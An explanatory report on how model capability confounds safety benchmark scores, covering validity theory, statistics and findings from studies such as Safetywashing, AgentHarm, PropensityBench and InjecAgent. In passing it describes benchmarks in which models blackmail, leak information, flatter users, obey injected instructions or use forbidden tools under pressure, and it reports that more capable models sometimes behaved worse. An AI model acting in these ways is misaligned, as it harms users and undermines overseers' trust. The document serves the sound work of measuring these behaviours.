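# Controlling for capability when measuring safety properties of AI models

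## What does it mean for capability to confound a safety score?

AI companies and outside researchers usually test models for safety with benchmarks. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as a data set paired with a scoring metric. In practice, that means a fixed list of prompts or tasks and a rule that turns a model's responses into a number. Some benchmarks test skills such as mathematics, while others are meant to measure a safety property, a trait such as honesty or the refusal of harmful requests. Companies and governments partly rely on such tests when they decide whether to release a model, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

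A safety score often depends on a model's skill as well as its disposition to behave safely. One model may fail to explain how to make a nerve agent because it refuses, and another because it lacks the chemistry knowledge. A benchmark that only checks for usable instructions gives both the same score, so a safety ranking based on that score may be poor evidence of how either model is disposed to behave.

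Capability is what a model can do when it tries, such as answering correctly or completing a task, while propensity is what it tends to do when it could do otherwise. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed et al., 2026) illustrates the difference with a system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks but has a gender or age bias. Its allocations are unfair or inefficient even though it could produce the best one, so more skill at scheduling wouldn't obviously help.

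A confound is something that affects a score other than the trait the score is meant to measure. Capability confounds a safety score when a more capable model would get a different score even if its safety property were the same. Researchers usually check for this across a panel, the set of models over which they compute a correlation or fit a regression.

### Scores and the traits behind them

Psychologists faced this problem long before language models existed, because they can't measure attributes such as anxiety or honesty directly. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) called such an attribute a construct, meaning one that the tester postulates and assumes test performance reflects. To interpret a score, they wrote, the tester has to ask, "What constructs account for variance in test performance?" A test has construct validity to the extent that the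 answer is the construct its makers intended to measure. The concern with a safety benchmark is that capability accounts for the variance in scores instead.

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, showed how researchers can investigate that question using correlations (numbers from −1 to 1 that measure how closely two sets of scores move together). Convergent validity means that a test agrees with other, independent tests of the same trait. Discriminant validity means that it agrees less with tests of different traits. Campbell and Fiske required both, because a test can fail by correlating too highly with something it was meant to differ from.

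A classic case is a test of "social intelligence" from the 1930s. Three of its subtests, on memory for names and faces, sense of humour, and recognition of mental states, correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31. But the humour subtest correlated at 0.48 with the comprehension subtest of an ordinary mental alertness test, and the mental-states subtest correlated at 0.47 with that test's vocabulary subtest. These correlations suggest that the people who scored well on "social intelligence" were those with high general ability.

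BBQ, a popular test of bias in language models, seems to have a similar problem. It asks questions about ambiguous social situations. For example, it might say that Maria and John both often go to the gym, then ask which of them is the strong one. The right answer is that the passage doesn't say. A sexist model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. When Desai and colleagues ranked models by BBQ accuracy, the ranking agreed more with those from reasoning benchmarks than with those from other bias benchmarks. They also found that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in recent commercial model releases, so the bias scores in those releases may actually measure reasoning.

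Psychologists call that mistake a jangle fallacy, in which people use two names for one trait and take them for two traits. *Detecting jingle and jangle fallacies by identifying consistencies and variabilities* (Hanfstingl, Oberleiter and colleagues) traces the idea to a 1927 book by the psychologist Truman Kelley, whose example was "intelligence" and "achievement". The opposite error, the jingle fallacy, is using one name for two traits. Safety benchmarks may suffer from both. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks sharing a safety label such as "refusal" or "bias" often correlated weakly with one another, as one would expect if the label covered several things. They do not treat this as proof that the benchmarks are badly constructed, since a concept like bias may have several parts.

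Capability is not the only confound. Campbell and Fiske described every test as a union of a trait and a method, both of which affect the score. Desai and colleagues found that whether two benchmarks both used a language model to grade free-text answers predicted the similarity of their rankings better than whether they tested the same concept. Controlling for capability does not remove method effects like this one.

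### The score equation

A simple model makes the argument easier to follow:

score = *a* + *b* × capability + *c* × propensity + error

Here *a* is a constant, *b* is how many points the score moves when capability rises by one unit and propensity stays fixed, and *c* is the same quantity for propensity, with capability fixed. The error term covers chance variation from the choice of test prompts, randomness in the model's answers, and grading mistakes. The equation resembles a small latent factor model. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) presents the latent factor model as the simplest mathematical way to express convergent and discriminant validity.

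If *b* is zero, capability doesn't confound the score. Whether *b* counts as large depends on how much the models differ. Suppose capability and the propensity to behave safely both run from 0 to 100, with *b* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.8. A new model is 20 points more capable than the old one and 5 points better behaved. Its safety score rises by 14 points, of which 10 come from capability (0.5 × 20) and 4 from propensity (0.8 × 5). Most of the improvement comes from capability, even though the score is more sensitive to each point of propensity. So *b* is large when *b* times the spread of capability in the panel is large relative to *c* times the spread of propensity.

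A correlation alone doesn't show how much a score changes with capability. A score could follow capability almost perfectly while moving only half a point between the weakest model and the strongest. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which named the practice of presenting capability gains as safety progress, therefore warns about benchmarks with both a high correlation and a high slope. The slope *b* can also be negative, as on a test where only competent models can do damage, so stronger models score worse.

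Researchers can't observe propensity directly, so they can usually only measure the slope of the score against capability. That slope equals *b* + *c* × *d*, where *d* is how much propensity rises, across the panel, with each unit of capability. If a benchmark measures honesty with *b* = 0, but the more capable models in the panel also happen to have had better honesty training, the slope will still be positive. A strong correlation with capability is therefore good reason to suspect a confound, but it can't establish one. Whether to correct for capability depends on why capability and safety are correlated.

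The equation is also only a straight-line approximation. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues argue that more capability improves performance, whereas too much or too little of a propensity can be harmful. For example, an investor can fail by being reckless or by being too frightened to act. They model success as a hill-shaped function of the propensity, high inside an ideal band and low on either side. A single number *c* can't describe this shape, and it approximates it reasonably well only when all the models in a panel are on the same slope.

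### Two models and a hundred harmful tasks

Suppose a tester gives two models the same 100 harmful tasks, such as writing working malware. Model A attempts 60 of them and completes 12. Model B attempts 20 and completes 18.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks attempted | 60 | 20 |
| Tasks completed | 12 | 18 |
| Score for harm avoided (100 minus tasks completed) | 88 | 82 |
| Score for refusal (100 minus tasks attempted) | 40 | 80 |

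A looks safer than B when measured by harm done, but B looks much safer when measured by willingness to do harm. Both calculations are correct. A is three times as willing to do harm, but for now it causes less because it is bad at carrying it out.

Which score to use depends on what someone wants to know. A person choosing which of these two models to deploy as is might reasonably care about completed harm, and A does better on that measure. A developer who plans to train a stronger version of A should care a great deal about its 60% willingness. With B's skill and the same willingness, A would complete 54 of the 100 tasks, while B with A's skill would complete 4. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) makes the general point that judging how likely dangerous capabilities are to cause harm requires assessing a system's propensity to use them.

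If safety means only how much harm a model does, an incompetent model can be the safer one. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) notes that GPT-5 may count as worse than the far weaker GPT-2 because it can produce harmful outputs, such as weapon designs, that GPT-2 cannot. That is a sensible judgment about risk, but a poor guide to whether safety training worked, because GPT-2 avoids these outputs only through lack of ability.

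Real benchmarks have the same ambiguity. AgentHarm gives models harmful multi-step tasks and measures how much of each task they carry out. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) turns this result into a safety score and points out that a failed harmful attempt counts as safe.

In this example, harm is the attempt rate times the completion rate, so propensity and capability multiply, whereas the score equation adds them. Taking logarithms reconciles the two, because the logarithm of a product is a sum. B does 1.5 times as much harm as A because it is a third as likely to attempt a harmful task but 4.5 times as likely to complete one it attempts. On the raw scale, the effect of capability depends on propensity. A model that never attempts a harmful task does no harm however capable it is, so its *b* is zero. If a model attempts every harmful task, any increase in its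 completion rate raises harm by the same amount.

### Correlation, regression, residuals and reliability

The corrections researchers propose rely on a few statistical tools. Five invented models can show how these tools work. In this example, capability is the percentage of questions a model answers correctly on a general knowledge test, and safety is the percentage of harmful prompts it refuses.

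| Model | Capability | Safety | Safety predicted from capability | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 40 | 50 | 48 | +2 |
| Q | 50 | 49 | 54 | −5 |
| R | 60 | 65 | 60 | +5 |
| S | 70 | 63 | 66 | −3 |
| T | 80 | 73 | 72 | +1 |

The Pearson correlation measures how close the points come to a straight line. The calculation multiplies each model's difference from the average capability (60) by its difference from the average safety score (60), then adds up the products, which gives 600. Dividing by √(1000 × 424), where 1000 and 424 are the sums of the squared differences for capability and safety, gives 0.92. A value of 1 would mean a perfect rising line, 0 no linear relation, and −1 a perfect falling line.

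The Spearman correlation does the same with ranks. The models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 from the bottom by capability and 2, 1, 4, 3, 5 by safety. Two neighbouring pairs have swapped places, and the correlation is 0.8. The Spearman correlation suits benchmark scores because it ignores the size of the gaps between them, and nobody knows whether going from 50 to 60 is as big a step as from 80 to 90.

A regression line is the straight line that predicts one score from the other with the smallest total squared error. Here it is safety = 24 + 0.6 × capability, so a model that scores ten points higher on capability is predicted to score six points higher on safety. A model's residual is its actual safety score minus its predicted one.

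Ranking the models by residual instead of raw score changes the order. T has the best raw safety score by eight points, but its residual is only +1 because a model that capable is expected to score about 72 anyway. R moves to the top, and P ranks above S despite refusing 13 fewer prompts in a hundred. Someone who trusts the residuals would conclude that R's developers did the best safety work and that T's developers mostly built a capable model.

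Whether the residuals can be trusted depends partly on their reliability, the share of their variance that is not measurement error. Suppose each safety score comes from 100 independent prompts. Chance then gives each score an error variance of about 23, in squared percentage points. The five safety scores have a variance of 106, so their reliability is about 0.78, which is respectable. The residuals have a variance of only about 21, no more than chance would produce. Regression has removed most of the real differences between the models but none of the noise, so R may have come first by luck.

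The choice of models also matters, especially with so few of them. Wang and colleagues first compared two agent-safety scores on seven models and found a Spearman correlation of −0.64, which looked like a trade-off between two kinds of safety. On 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

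Normalisation is any procedure meant to remove the effect of capability from a safety score. The methods fall into three families. Ratio and difference measures divide the safety score by a capability baseline or subtract the baseline from it. Residualisation uses regression to predict the safety score from capability and keeps the residual, as in the table above. Matched difficulty compares models only on items, or at settings, where their baseline performance is equal.

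## How closely do safety benchmark scores follow capability?

Whether these corrections are worth making depends on how closely safety scores follow capability. In 2024, Ren and colleagues made the first large attempt to measure this, testing dozens of openly available language models on a wide range of safety benchmarks. They correlated the scores on each benchmark with a single measure of general capability and found that around half of the benchmarks followed capability closely.

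The study analysed 26 chat models and 27 base models separately. A base model has only been trained to predict text, while a chat model has had further training to follow instructions and, usually, to refuse some requests. The models ranged in size from half a billion parameters (Qwen-1.5 0.5B) to 180 billion (Falcon 180B). The main analysis left out closed models such as GPT-4o, because outsiders can't easily get the word probabilities that some of the benchmarks need.

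### From twelve benchmarks to one number

The method has three steps.

1. Put the models' scores on twelve capability benchmarks into a table, with one row per model and one column per benchmark. The twelve include MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and several tests of common sense. Rescale each column to have mean 0 and variance 1, so that no benchmark counts for more just because its scores are more spread out.
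2. Combine the twelve columns into a capability index by principal component analysis. The index is a weighted sum, *w*₁*z*₁ + … + *w*₁₂*z*₁₂, where each *z* is a model's rescaled score on one benchmark. The analysis picks the weights that make the index vary as much as possible across the models, subject to the squared weights adding up to 1.
3. Orient each safety benchmark so that a higher score means safer, and compute its Spearman correlation with the index. This is the benchmark's capability correlation.

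Among the chat models, the index runs from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B. These numbers only have meaning within the panel, because adding or removing models would change them.

The index captured 70.8% of the variance in the chat models' capability scores and 78.3% in the base models'. These percentages mostly reflect how strongly the capability benchmarks correlate with one another. If every pair of *k* benchmarks correlated at *r*, the index would capture (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k* of the variance. The chat models' 12 capability benchmarks had an average pairwise correlation of 0.675, so the formula gives 70%. The index correlates at 0.90 with the medical exam benchmark MedQA but only 0.62 with the competition mathematics benchmark MATH, so it may not capture some of the effect of mathematical skill on a safety score.

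Ren and colleagues also correlated the safety scores with the computation used to train each model, which they could estimate for 21 of the 26 chat models. These correlations were usually close to those with the index. Scores on ETHICS, a test of moral judgment, had a correlation of 0.82 with both.

### Which benchmarks follow capability

For comparison, Ren and colleagues note that scores on the math sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams meant to test much the same thing, correlate at about 0.82. They treat correlations below 0.40 as low.

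| Benchmark | What it tests | Chat models | Base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long passages | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| ETHICS | Recognising what is morally acceptable | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text adventure games | −0.50 | −0.48 |
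| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 | −0.66 |
| Three jailbreak tests | Resisting prompts designed to defeat refusal training | −0.28 to −0.43 | −0.62 to −0.79 |
| WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber attacks | −0.81 to −0.88 | −0.88 to −0.93 |

The benchmarks that correlate highly with capability mostly test what a model knows or can work out. ETHICS tests whether a model can recognise wrongdoing, whereas MACHIAVELLI measures how it behaves when wrongdoing is rewarded. Ren and colleagues suggest this distinction between knowledge and propensity but warn against relying on it without measuring the correlation.

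The scoring rule can matter as much as the questions. On the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, chat models' scores have a correlation with capability of 0.81. When the models write their own answers and a grader checks only whether they are true, the correlation is 0.33. When the answers must be both true and informative, it is 0.73. The truth-only correlation is probably lower because a model can avoid saying anything false by answering "I have no comment", which takes no knowledge. Ren and colleagues found an even larger difference between two ways of scoring calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

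The correlation with capability also differs greatly between two sets of questions in the bias benchmark BBQ. In chat models, it is −0.37 on the ambiguous questions and 0.77 on the questions where the passage settles the answer. BBQ includes the second set as a check on reading comprehension, but according to Ren and colleagues, developers including Google DeepMind have reported it as a safety result. A BBQ score that pools the two sets would partly measure reading comprehension.

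The claim that about half of safety benchmarks follow capability depends on which benchmarks count as safety benchmarks. Ren and colleagues included QuALITY and GPQA (a set of graduate-level science questions) because researchers use them in experiments on supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Few people would say either one tests whether a model is safe. They also included Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, as a test of alignment with human preferences. Later studies of the same problem use GPQA and Chatbot Arena to measure capability. Dropping these borderline cases would lower the fraction, but it wouldn't change the results for ETHICS or TruthfulQA.

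### Negative correlations

Ren and colleagues are right that WMDP is not prone to safetywashing, in the sense that a developer can't improve its WMDP score simply by training a bigger model. But for someone comparing the safety of two models, a strong negative correlation with capability is as much of a problem as a strong positive one. The square of a rank correlation gives the share of variance that the two sets of ranks have in common. This share is 77% for the biological part of WMDP and 68% for ETHICS, so by this measure the WMDP score is tied more closely to capability.

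This is unsurprising, because WMDP consists of questions about hazardous subjects, and Ren and colleagues invert the accuracy so that wrong answers count as safe. A model that guesses at random would get one of the best safety scores. Differences in score between models therefore mostly reflect capability, with more capable models tending to score as less safe. The benchmark is still useful for checking whether a technique has removed dangerous knowledge from a particular model, since the tester can compare that model's scores before and after.

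The sycophancy result is harder to interpret. More capable models may be more inclined to flatter, which would be a real difference in propensity. Or weaker models may be just as inclined to flatter but worse at working out what the user wants to hear, which would be a confound. Either could produce the observed correlation. Chat training is probably not the whole explanation, because the correlation is almost identical in base models.

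### How much can 26 models show?

A correlation computed from 26 models is imprecise. The usual approximation for a 95% confidence interval converts the correlation *r* to arctanh(*r*), adds and subtracts 1.96/√(*n* − 3), where *n* is the number of models, and converts the two results back. For *r* = 0.40, Ren and colleagues' cutoff for a low correlation, the interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.68. So a benchmark at the cutoff could be almost unrelated to capability, or as strongly correlated with it as two typical capability benchmarks are with each other.

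This problem doesn't affect the highest correlations. The interval runs from about 0.62 to 0.91 for TruthfulQA, and from −0.60 to 0.12 for the jailbreak test with the weakest correlation (−0.28). The study is therefore good evidence that some safety benchmarks follow capability closely, but much weaker evidence that any particular benchmark doesn't.

Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because the formula treats the models as independent. Eight of the 26 chat models are different sizes of Qwen-1.5, and all 26 come from eight developers. Models from one developer tend to share training data and methods, so an eighth Qwen model adds less information than a model from a new developer.

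The correlation also depends on how widely the models in the panel vary in capability. People choosing between models usually compare a few strong ones, not a strong one with a model of half a billion parameters. If a safety score correlates with capability at 0.81 across a wide panel, the correlation falls to about 0.57 among models whose capability varies half as much, assuming a straight-line relation with equal scatter throughout. The benchmark measures safety no better than before. A weak correlation among leading models may therefore just mean that the models have similar capability.

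### Capability or safety training?

A commenter on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the forum post that presented the study, raised the more basic objection that the correlations may reflect the history of AI development more than the benchmarks themselves. More capable models tend to be newer, and newer models may have had more safety training, which could produce the correlations by itself. The commenter added that if future developers routinely removed hazardous knowledge from their best models, WMDP would start to correlate positively with capability. Someone could also lower a benchmark's correlation on purpose by choosing which models to include.

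One of the study's authors largely agreed, accepting in a reply in *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* that the correlations aren't causal, that they depend on both the models and the capability benchmarks chosen, and that they may not hold for later models. The author defended them as a practical starting point for working out which safety problems will remain as models grow, and suggested that the method makes most sense within one class of models (those trained with the same mix of techniques) or even one model family.

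Base models haven't had the training that turns them into chat models, so their results can partly test the objection. If safety training explained the correlations, they should mostly disappear in base models. But the correlations in base models are still 0.70 for ETHICS, 0.70 for TruthfulQA and 0.91 for QuALITY, so the objection seems weak for the tests of knowledge.

Ren and colleagues say that their results generally don't change much in base models, but the jailbreak results do. The correlation between capability and safety scores on human-written jailbreaks is −0.79 in base models and only −0.31 in chat models. A plausible explanation is that base models rarely refuse anything, so their scores mainly depend on how well they can produce the harmful text, which more capable models do better. Chat models also differ in how much refusal training they have had, which weakens the correlation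 with capability.

If that's right, capability can affect a benchmark's scores even when its correlation with them is low. In the score equation from the previous section, the slope of the score against capability is *b* + *c* × *d*. On a jailbreak test, *b* may well be negative, because more capable models give more usable harmful answers. If those models have also had better refusal training, *d* is positive and the two terms partly cancel, which can make the correlation low.

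The correlations can also change as models improve. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* mentions that TruthfulQA scores seemed to follow scale less closely in earlier, weaker models, and predicts a similar shift for sycophancy.

### Newer models and agents

The models in the 2024 study are now old, and most of its benchmarks test single answers. Wang and colleagues looked at models that act as agents, meaning that they use tools and carry out tasks in several steps. For capability they used a composite of MMLU and GPQA, which they measured themselves under the same conditions for every model. They compared it with three outcomes:

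- success on 40 customer-service tasks;
- safety in fictional scenarios where a model can blackmail someone or leak information, which they call misalignment safety;
- safety on 50 forbidden requests, each combined with three known jailbreaks.

They started with up to 22 models released in 2024–25. In July 2026 they added newer models and repeated the two safety tests.

| Outcome | Correlation with capability, original panel | Correlation with capability, expanded panel |
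|---|---|---|
| Task success | +0.60 (20 models) | not repeated |
| Misalignment safety | −0.44 (21 models) | −0.16 (40 models) |
| Jailbreak safety | +0.08 (21 models) | +0.34 (41 models) |

In the original panel, more capable models were better at their work but, if anything, more willing to blackmail or leak. The difference between these two correlations with capability is the best-supported result here. On the 20 models with both scores, it is 1.00, with a 95% interval from 0.49 to 1.48. The misalignment correlation alone is less certain, because its interval, −0.85 to +0.09, includes zero.

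The correlation also shrank when the panel grew, and was +0.07 among the 19 added models alone. Wang and colleagues point out that the interval for this change includes zero, as does the interval for the change in jailbreak safety. So the data don't show whether the relation between capability and safety has changed in newer models, perhaps because developers have started training against this kind of behaviour, or whether the original panel was unusual.

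Capability also leaves most of the differences in safety scores between models unexplained. OpenAI's o3-mini, xAI's Grok-4.3 and DeepSeek-V3 have similar composite scores, but their misalignment safety scores are 0.99, 0.70 and 0.19.

Wang and colleagues also computed correlations within single developers, which is close to what the forum reply recommended. For misalignment safety, the correlation was +0.71 across five Anthropic models and +0.59 across eight OpenAI models, but −0.90 across five Qwen models and −1.00 across four Mistral models. How safety changes as models improve may therefore depend on who trains them. But the groups are tiny. If capability and safety were unrelated, four models would still fall into a perfectly reversed order one time in 24.

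*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten frontier models in ten languages, for 100 model-language pairs. Across these pairs, accuracy on a multilingual version of MMLU correlated at −0.47 with attack success rate and at +0.84 with a cultural sensitivity score. When the paper subtracted each model's average and each language's average, the correlations weakened to −0.03 and +0.23. These adjusted correlations show whether a model that is unusually capable in a language is also unusually safe in it.

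That result suggests that knowledge isn't what makes models safer in one language than another. Average accuracy was 89.2% in English and 87.7% in Spanish, while attacks succeeded 34.5% of the time in English and 48.3% in Spanish. A 1.5-point gap in accuracy seems unlikely to explain a 13.8-point gap in attack success. The result doesn't rule out capability as a confound, though, because subtracting the averages removes the comparison between more and less capable models.

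### Small panels and null results

Many safety benchmarks come with results for a dozen models or fewer, and correlations across so few models can be badly misleading. Wang and colleagues give two examples from their own work. One is the apparent trade-off described in the previous section, which disappeared when they went from seven models to 18.

The other example is R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model reads records of an agent's actions and judges whether they are unsafe. The correlation between a model's MMLU score and the share of harmless records it correctly judged safe was 0.85 across the first nine models but 0.16 across 20. The standard 95% confidence interval for the nine-model result would have run from roughly 0.4 to 0.97, which excludes the later value. The formulas for such intervals assume that the models are a random sample, but researchers test whichever models they can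 get.

Results on R-Judge also depend heavily on the scoring rule. Across the same 20 models, the correlation with MMLU is 0.76 for the headline score, F1, but 0.16 for the score on harmless records alone. F1 gives credit for spotting unsafe records but none directly for passing harmless ones. A program that always answered "unsafe" would get an F1 of 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues were able to score.

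Testing a small panel of models can also make safety scores look unrelated to capability. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tried to remove the influence of capability by design. It gives an agent a task and two tools for completing it, one safe and the other harmful and explicitly forbidden. The safe tool always returns an error, and messages put the agent under growing pressure to finish, for example with a deadline or a threat to replace it. The score is the share of scenarios in which the agent ever uses the harmful tool. Because that tool is simulated, a model doesn't need real skill at hacking or chemistry to misuse it.

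Across 12 models, the scores ranged from 10.5% for OpenAI's o3 to 79.0% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The correlation between safety and the models' Chatbot Arena ratings was only about 0.10, and Sehwag and colleagues conclude that capability is "largely decoupled" from propensity. A low correlation is what one would hope to see from a benchmark designed to separate the two, but with only 12 models the 95% interval runs from about −0.50 to +0.64. The data are therefore also compatible with a fairly strong relation in either direction, and the benchmark's design is better evidence for the separation than the correlation is.

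The design also has weaknesses. The harmful tool needs no inputs, while the safe one requires the agent to gather information first, so a model that is bad at using tools might find the harmful one easier. The wording of the scenarios also has a large effect. When Sehwag and colleagues gave the harmful tool an innocent name but kept the warnings about it, the score of OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8% to 59.3%, and the model fell from third safest of the 12 to fifth.

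Another way to look for a shared influence of capability is to check whether safety benchmarks rank models similarly. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, ran 12 models on four agent-safety benchmarks and measured the agreement between the rankings with Kendall's *W*, which is 1 for identical rankings and averages about 0.25 for four unrelated ones. They found a *W* of 0.10, which corresponds to an average correlation of about −0.2 between pairs of benchmarks.

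If two rankings each correlate with capability at 0.8, their correlation with each other must be at least 0.28. So these four benchmarks can't all be following capability closely in the same direction. Some scores might rise with capability while others fall, as task success and misalignment safety did in the original panel of Wang and colleagues. Li and colleagues describe another benchmark, AgentMisalignment, on which more capable agents behaved worse on average.

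Desai and colleagues found that safety benchmarks with the same label often disagreed, while capability benchmarks with the same label agreed consistently. They also tried to predict models' answers to individual questions, using either one trait shared by all the benchmarks with a given label or a separate trait for each benchmark. Using the shared trait reduced predictive accuracy nearly three times as much for safety benchmarks as for capability benchmarks. The correlation with capability therefore has to be measured separately for each safety benchmark, scoring rule and panel, rather than for "safety" in general.

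Ren and colleagues recommended that anyone publishing a new safety benchmark report its correlation with capability. Of the 40 agent benchmarks that Li and colleagues catalogued, 24 score only safety and don't measure how well the agent does its task, so a reader can't tell whether a safe agent was careful or just incompetent.

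## When does a refusal score measure incompetence instead of restraint?

A model given a harmful request can refuse, try and fail, try and succeed, or produce something incoherent that is neither a refusal nor an attempt. Most benchmarks turn these outcomes into a single number, but the score for a failed attempt or an incoherent answer varies between benchmarks.

Suppose a model gets 100 harmful requests. It refuses 40, tries and fails at 25, succeeds at 20 and answers 15 incoherently. Four common scoring rules give it safety scores between 40 and 80.

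| Scoring rule | Refused (40) | Failed (25) | Succeeded (20) | Incoherent (15) | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of requests refused | Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | 40 |
| Share of harmful tasks not completed | Safe | Safe | Unsafe | Safe | 80 |
| Safe share of valid runs | Safe | Left out | Unsafe | Left out | 67 |
| Average label, with half marks for ambiguous answers | Safe | Half | Unsafe | Half | 60 |

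Suppose the model still refuses the same requests but now succeeds at everything else. It then scores 40 under all four rules, so the points above 40 that it earned before under three of them came entirely from incompetence.

### Failed attempts that count as safe

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly et al., 2024) contains 110 explicitly malicious tasks, each requiring two to eight simulated tools. In one, the agent must find a passport forger on the dark web and order a fake passport by email. The grader checks whether the agent used all the right tools, used them in the right order, emailed the right address and asked for the right thing. An agent that passes only some of the checks gets partial credit.

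The benchmark is designed to reward competence, which makes sense for measuring harm because an attack that makes an agent willing but incoherent is less worrying than one that leaves its skills intact. But if someone subtracts the harm score from 1 and reads the result as restraint, a failed attempt counts as safe.

Andriushchenko and colleagues looked at why GPT-3.5 Turbo did less harm than GPT-4o on some tasks. GPT-3.5 Turbo more often invented inputs for its tools and recovered less well from the resulting errors. It also called tools simultaneously when one needed another's output, and it sometimes messaged one person when the task required messaging several. These mistakes lower the harm score even though they don't reflect restraint.

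Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm safety score (0.89) of the 18 models that Wang and colleagues compared, but the second-lowest score on the science benchmark GPQA. The safety score doesn't show whether the model refused the tasks or failed to use the tools. It may have refused often, since the largest Llama 3.1 model refused 88.3% of the tasks in the original AgentHarm study. But it may also have failed to use the tools, because Andriushchenko and colleagues noticed that Llama 3.1 models often struggled to write tool calls in the right format.

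Among strong models, though, refusals seem to explain most of the differences in harm scores. Mistral Large 2 refused 1.1% of the tasks and had a harm score of 82.2%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 85.2% and had a harm score of 13.5%. AgentHarm safety scores also agree well with those from a separate jailbreak test, even after adjusting for capability. Capability probably confounds comparisons most when they include weak models.

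### Leaving failures out

Another approach is to drop the runs that failed. *LPS-BENCH* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 agents 570 long tasks, some malicious and others just ambiguous. For example, a user asks for theatre tickets to be paid for with the card from last time, but has three cards on file. An unsafe agent guesses and spends $2,400 instead of asking which card to use.

A judge model labels each run safe, unsafe or failed, and the safe rate is safe/(safe + unsafe). This rate excludes runs with a technical failure unless the agent had already done something unsafe, in which case the run counts as unsafe.

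This rule can penalise unreliable agents by changing which runs count towards the score. For example, two agents might each do something unsafe in 50 of 100 runs. The first never crashes, so its safe rate is 50%. The second crashes near the end of 40% of its runs. All 50 of its unsafe runs still count, because the violation came before the crash, but 20 of its 50 safe runs are excluded. Its safe rate is therefore 30/80, or 37.5%, although it is just as careful as the first.

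Chen and colleagues found that safe rates rose with agents' ability to follow instructions, and point out that the rates don't measure how reliably an agent finishes its work. The published rates for the nine types of risk fit denominators that add up to 570 for each model, so the exclusion rule seems to have removed few runs or none and probably didn't produce the rise.

A likelier explanation is that some of the cases test skill directly. One of the nine risk types is inefficient planning, such as running jobs one after another when they could run in parallel. Claude-4.5-Sonnet was safe in 95.5% of these cases and Llama-3.1-8B in 4.5%, which looks more like a difference in planning ability than in caution.

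Exclusions matter much more on InjecAgent, which tests whether agents obey malicious instructions hidden in the data they read. Wang and colleagues found that the share of usable outputs ranged from 38.7% to 100% across 22 models and had a correlation of 0.55 with capability. They then scored every model three ways.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Usable outputs | 116 of 300 | 297 of 300 |
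| Safety score, unusable outputs left out | 31.9 | 71.0 |
| Safety score, unusable outputs counted as safe | 73.7 | 71.3 |
| Safety score, unusable outputs counted as successful attacks | 12.3 | 70.3 |

The Gemini model's score barely changes, while the Llama model can score slightly ahead of it or far behind. A reader who sees only one of these scores can't tell that most of the Llama model's outputs were unusable.

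### Incoherent answers and automatic judges

An incompetent model can look safe on AgentHarm but can look dangerous under other graders. For *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) four small models on five harmless data sets. They then gave the models 1,840 harmful prompts and had Llama Guard, a model trained to flag unsafe text, judge the answers.

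Two of the data sets call for very short answers, since ARC consists of multiple-choice science questions and BoolQ of yes-or-no questions about a passage. Some models overgeneralized this format and started answering harmful requests with a single letter or word. Llama Guard often classified these answers as unsafe, even though a single letter can't help anyone do anything dangerous.

| Answers judged harmful | Before fine-tuning | After ARC (one-letter answers) | After Science10k (worked answers) |
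|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B | 27.0% | 48.7% | 14.2% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 6.8% | 35.8% | 5.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1% | 6.5% | 3.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.4% | 10.7% | 10.8% |

The large jumps occur only in the two Qwen models. For Qwen-3-4B, Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that the harmful rate rose with the perplexity of the answers. Perplexity measures how poorly another language model predicts the text, and it is high for gibberish. Someone who saw only the judge's verdicts would conclude that school science questions had destroyed the safety training of both Qwen models. The researchers recommend always reporting perplexity next to safety scores.

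This error can also make a safety technique look more effective than it is. SafeLoRA restricts fine-tuning to preserve a model's safety training, and it cut Qwen-3-4B's harmful rate after fine-tuning on ARC from 48.7% to as little as 4.5%. But Vishnubhotla and colleagues note that it also reduces the incoherence, so some of this improvement probably doesn't come from restraint.

A model can answer a dangerous request coherently but give only harmless information, so its compliance rate can differ from its rate of harmful responses. After models were fine-tuned on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, a refusal judge classified their responses as compliant more often than Llama Guard classified them as harmful. In the smallest model, the harmful rate fell over five rounds of training while the compliance rate rose.

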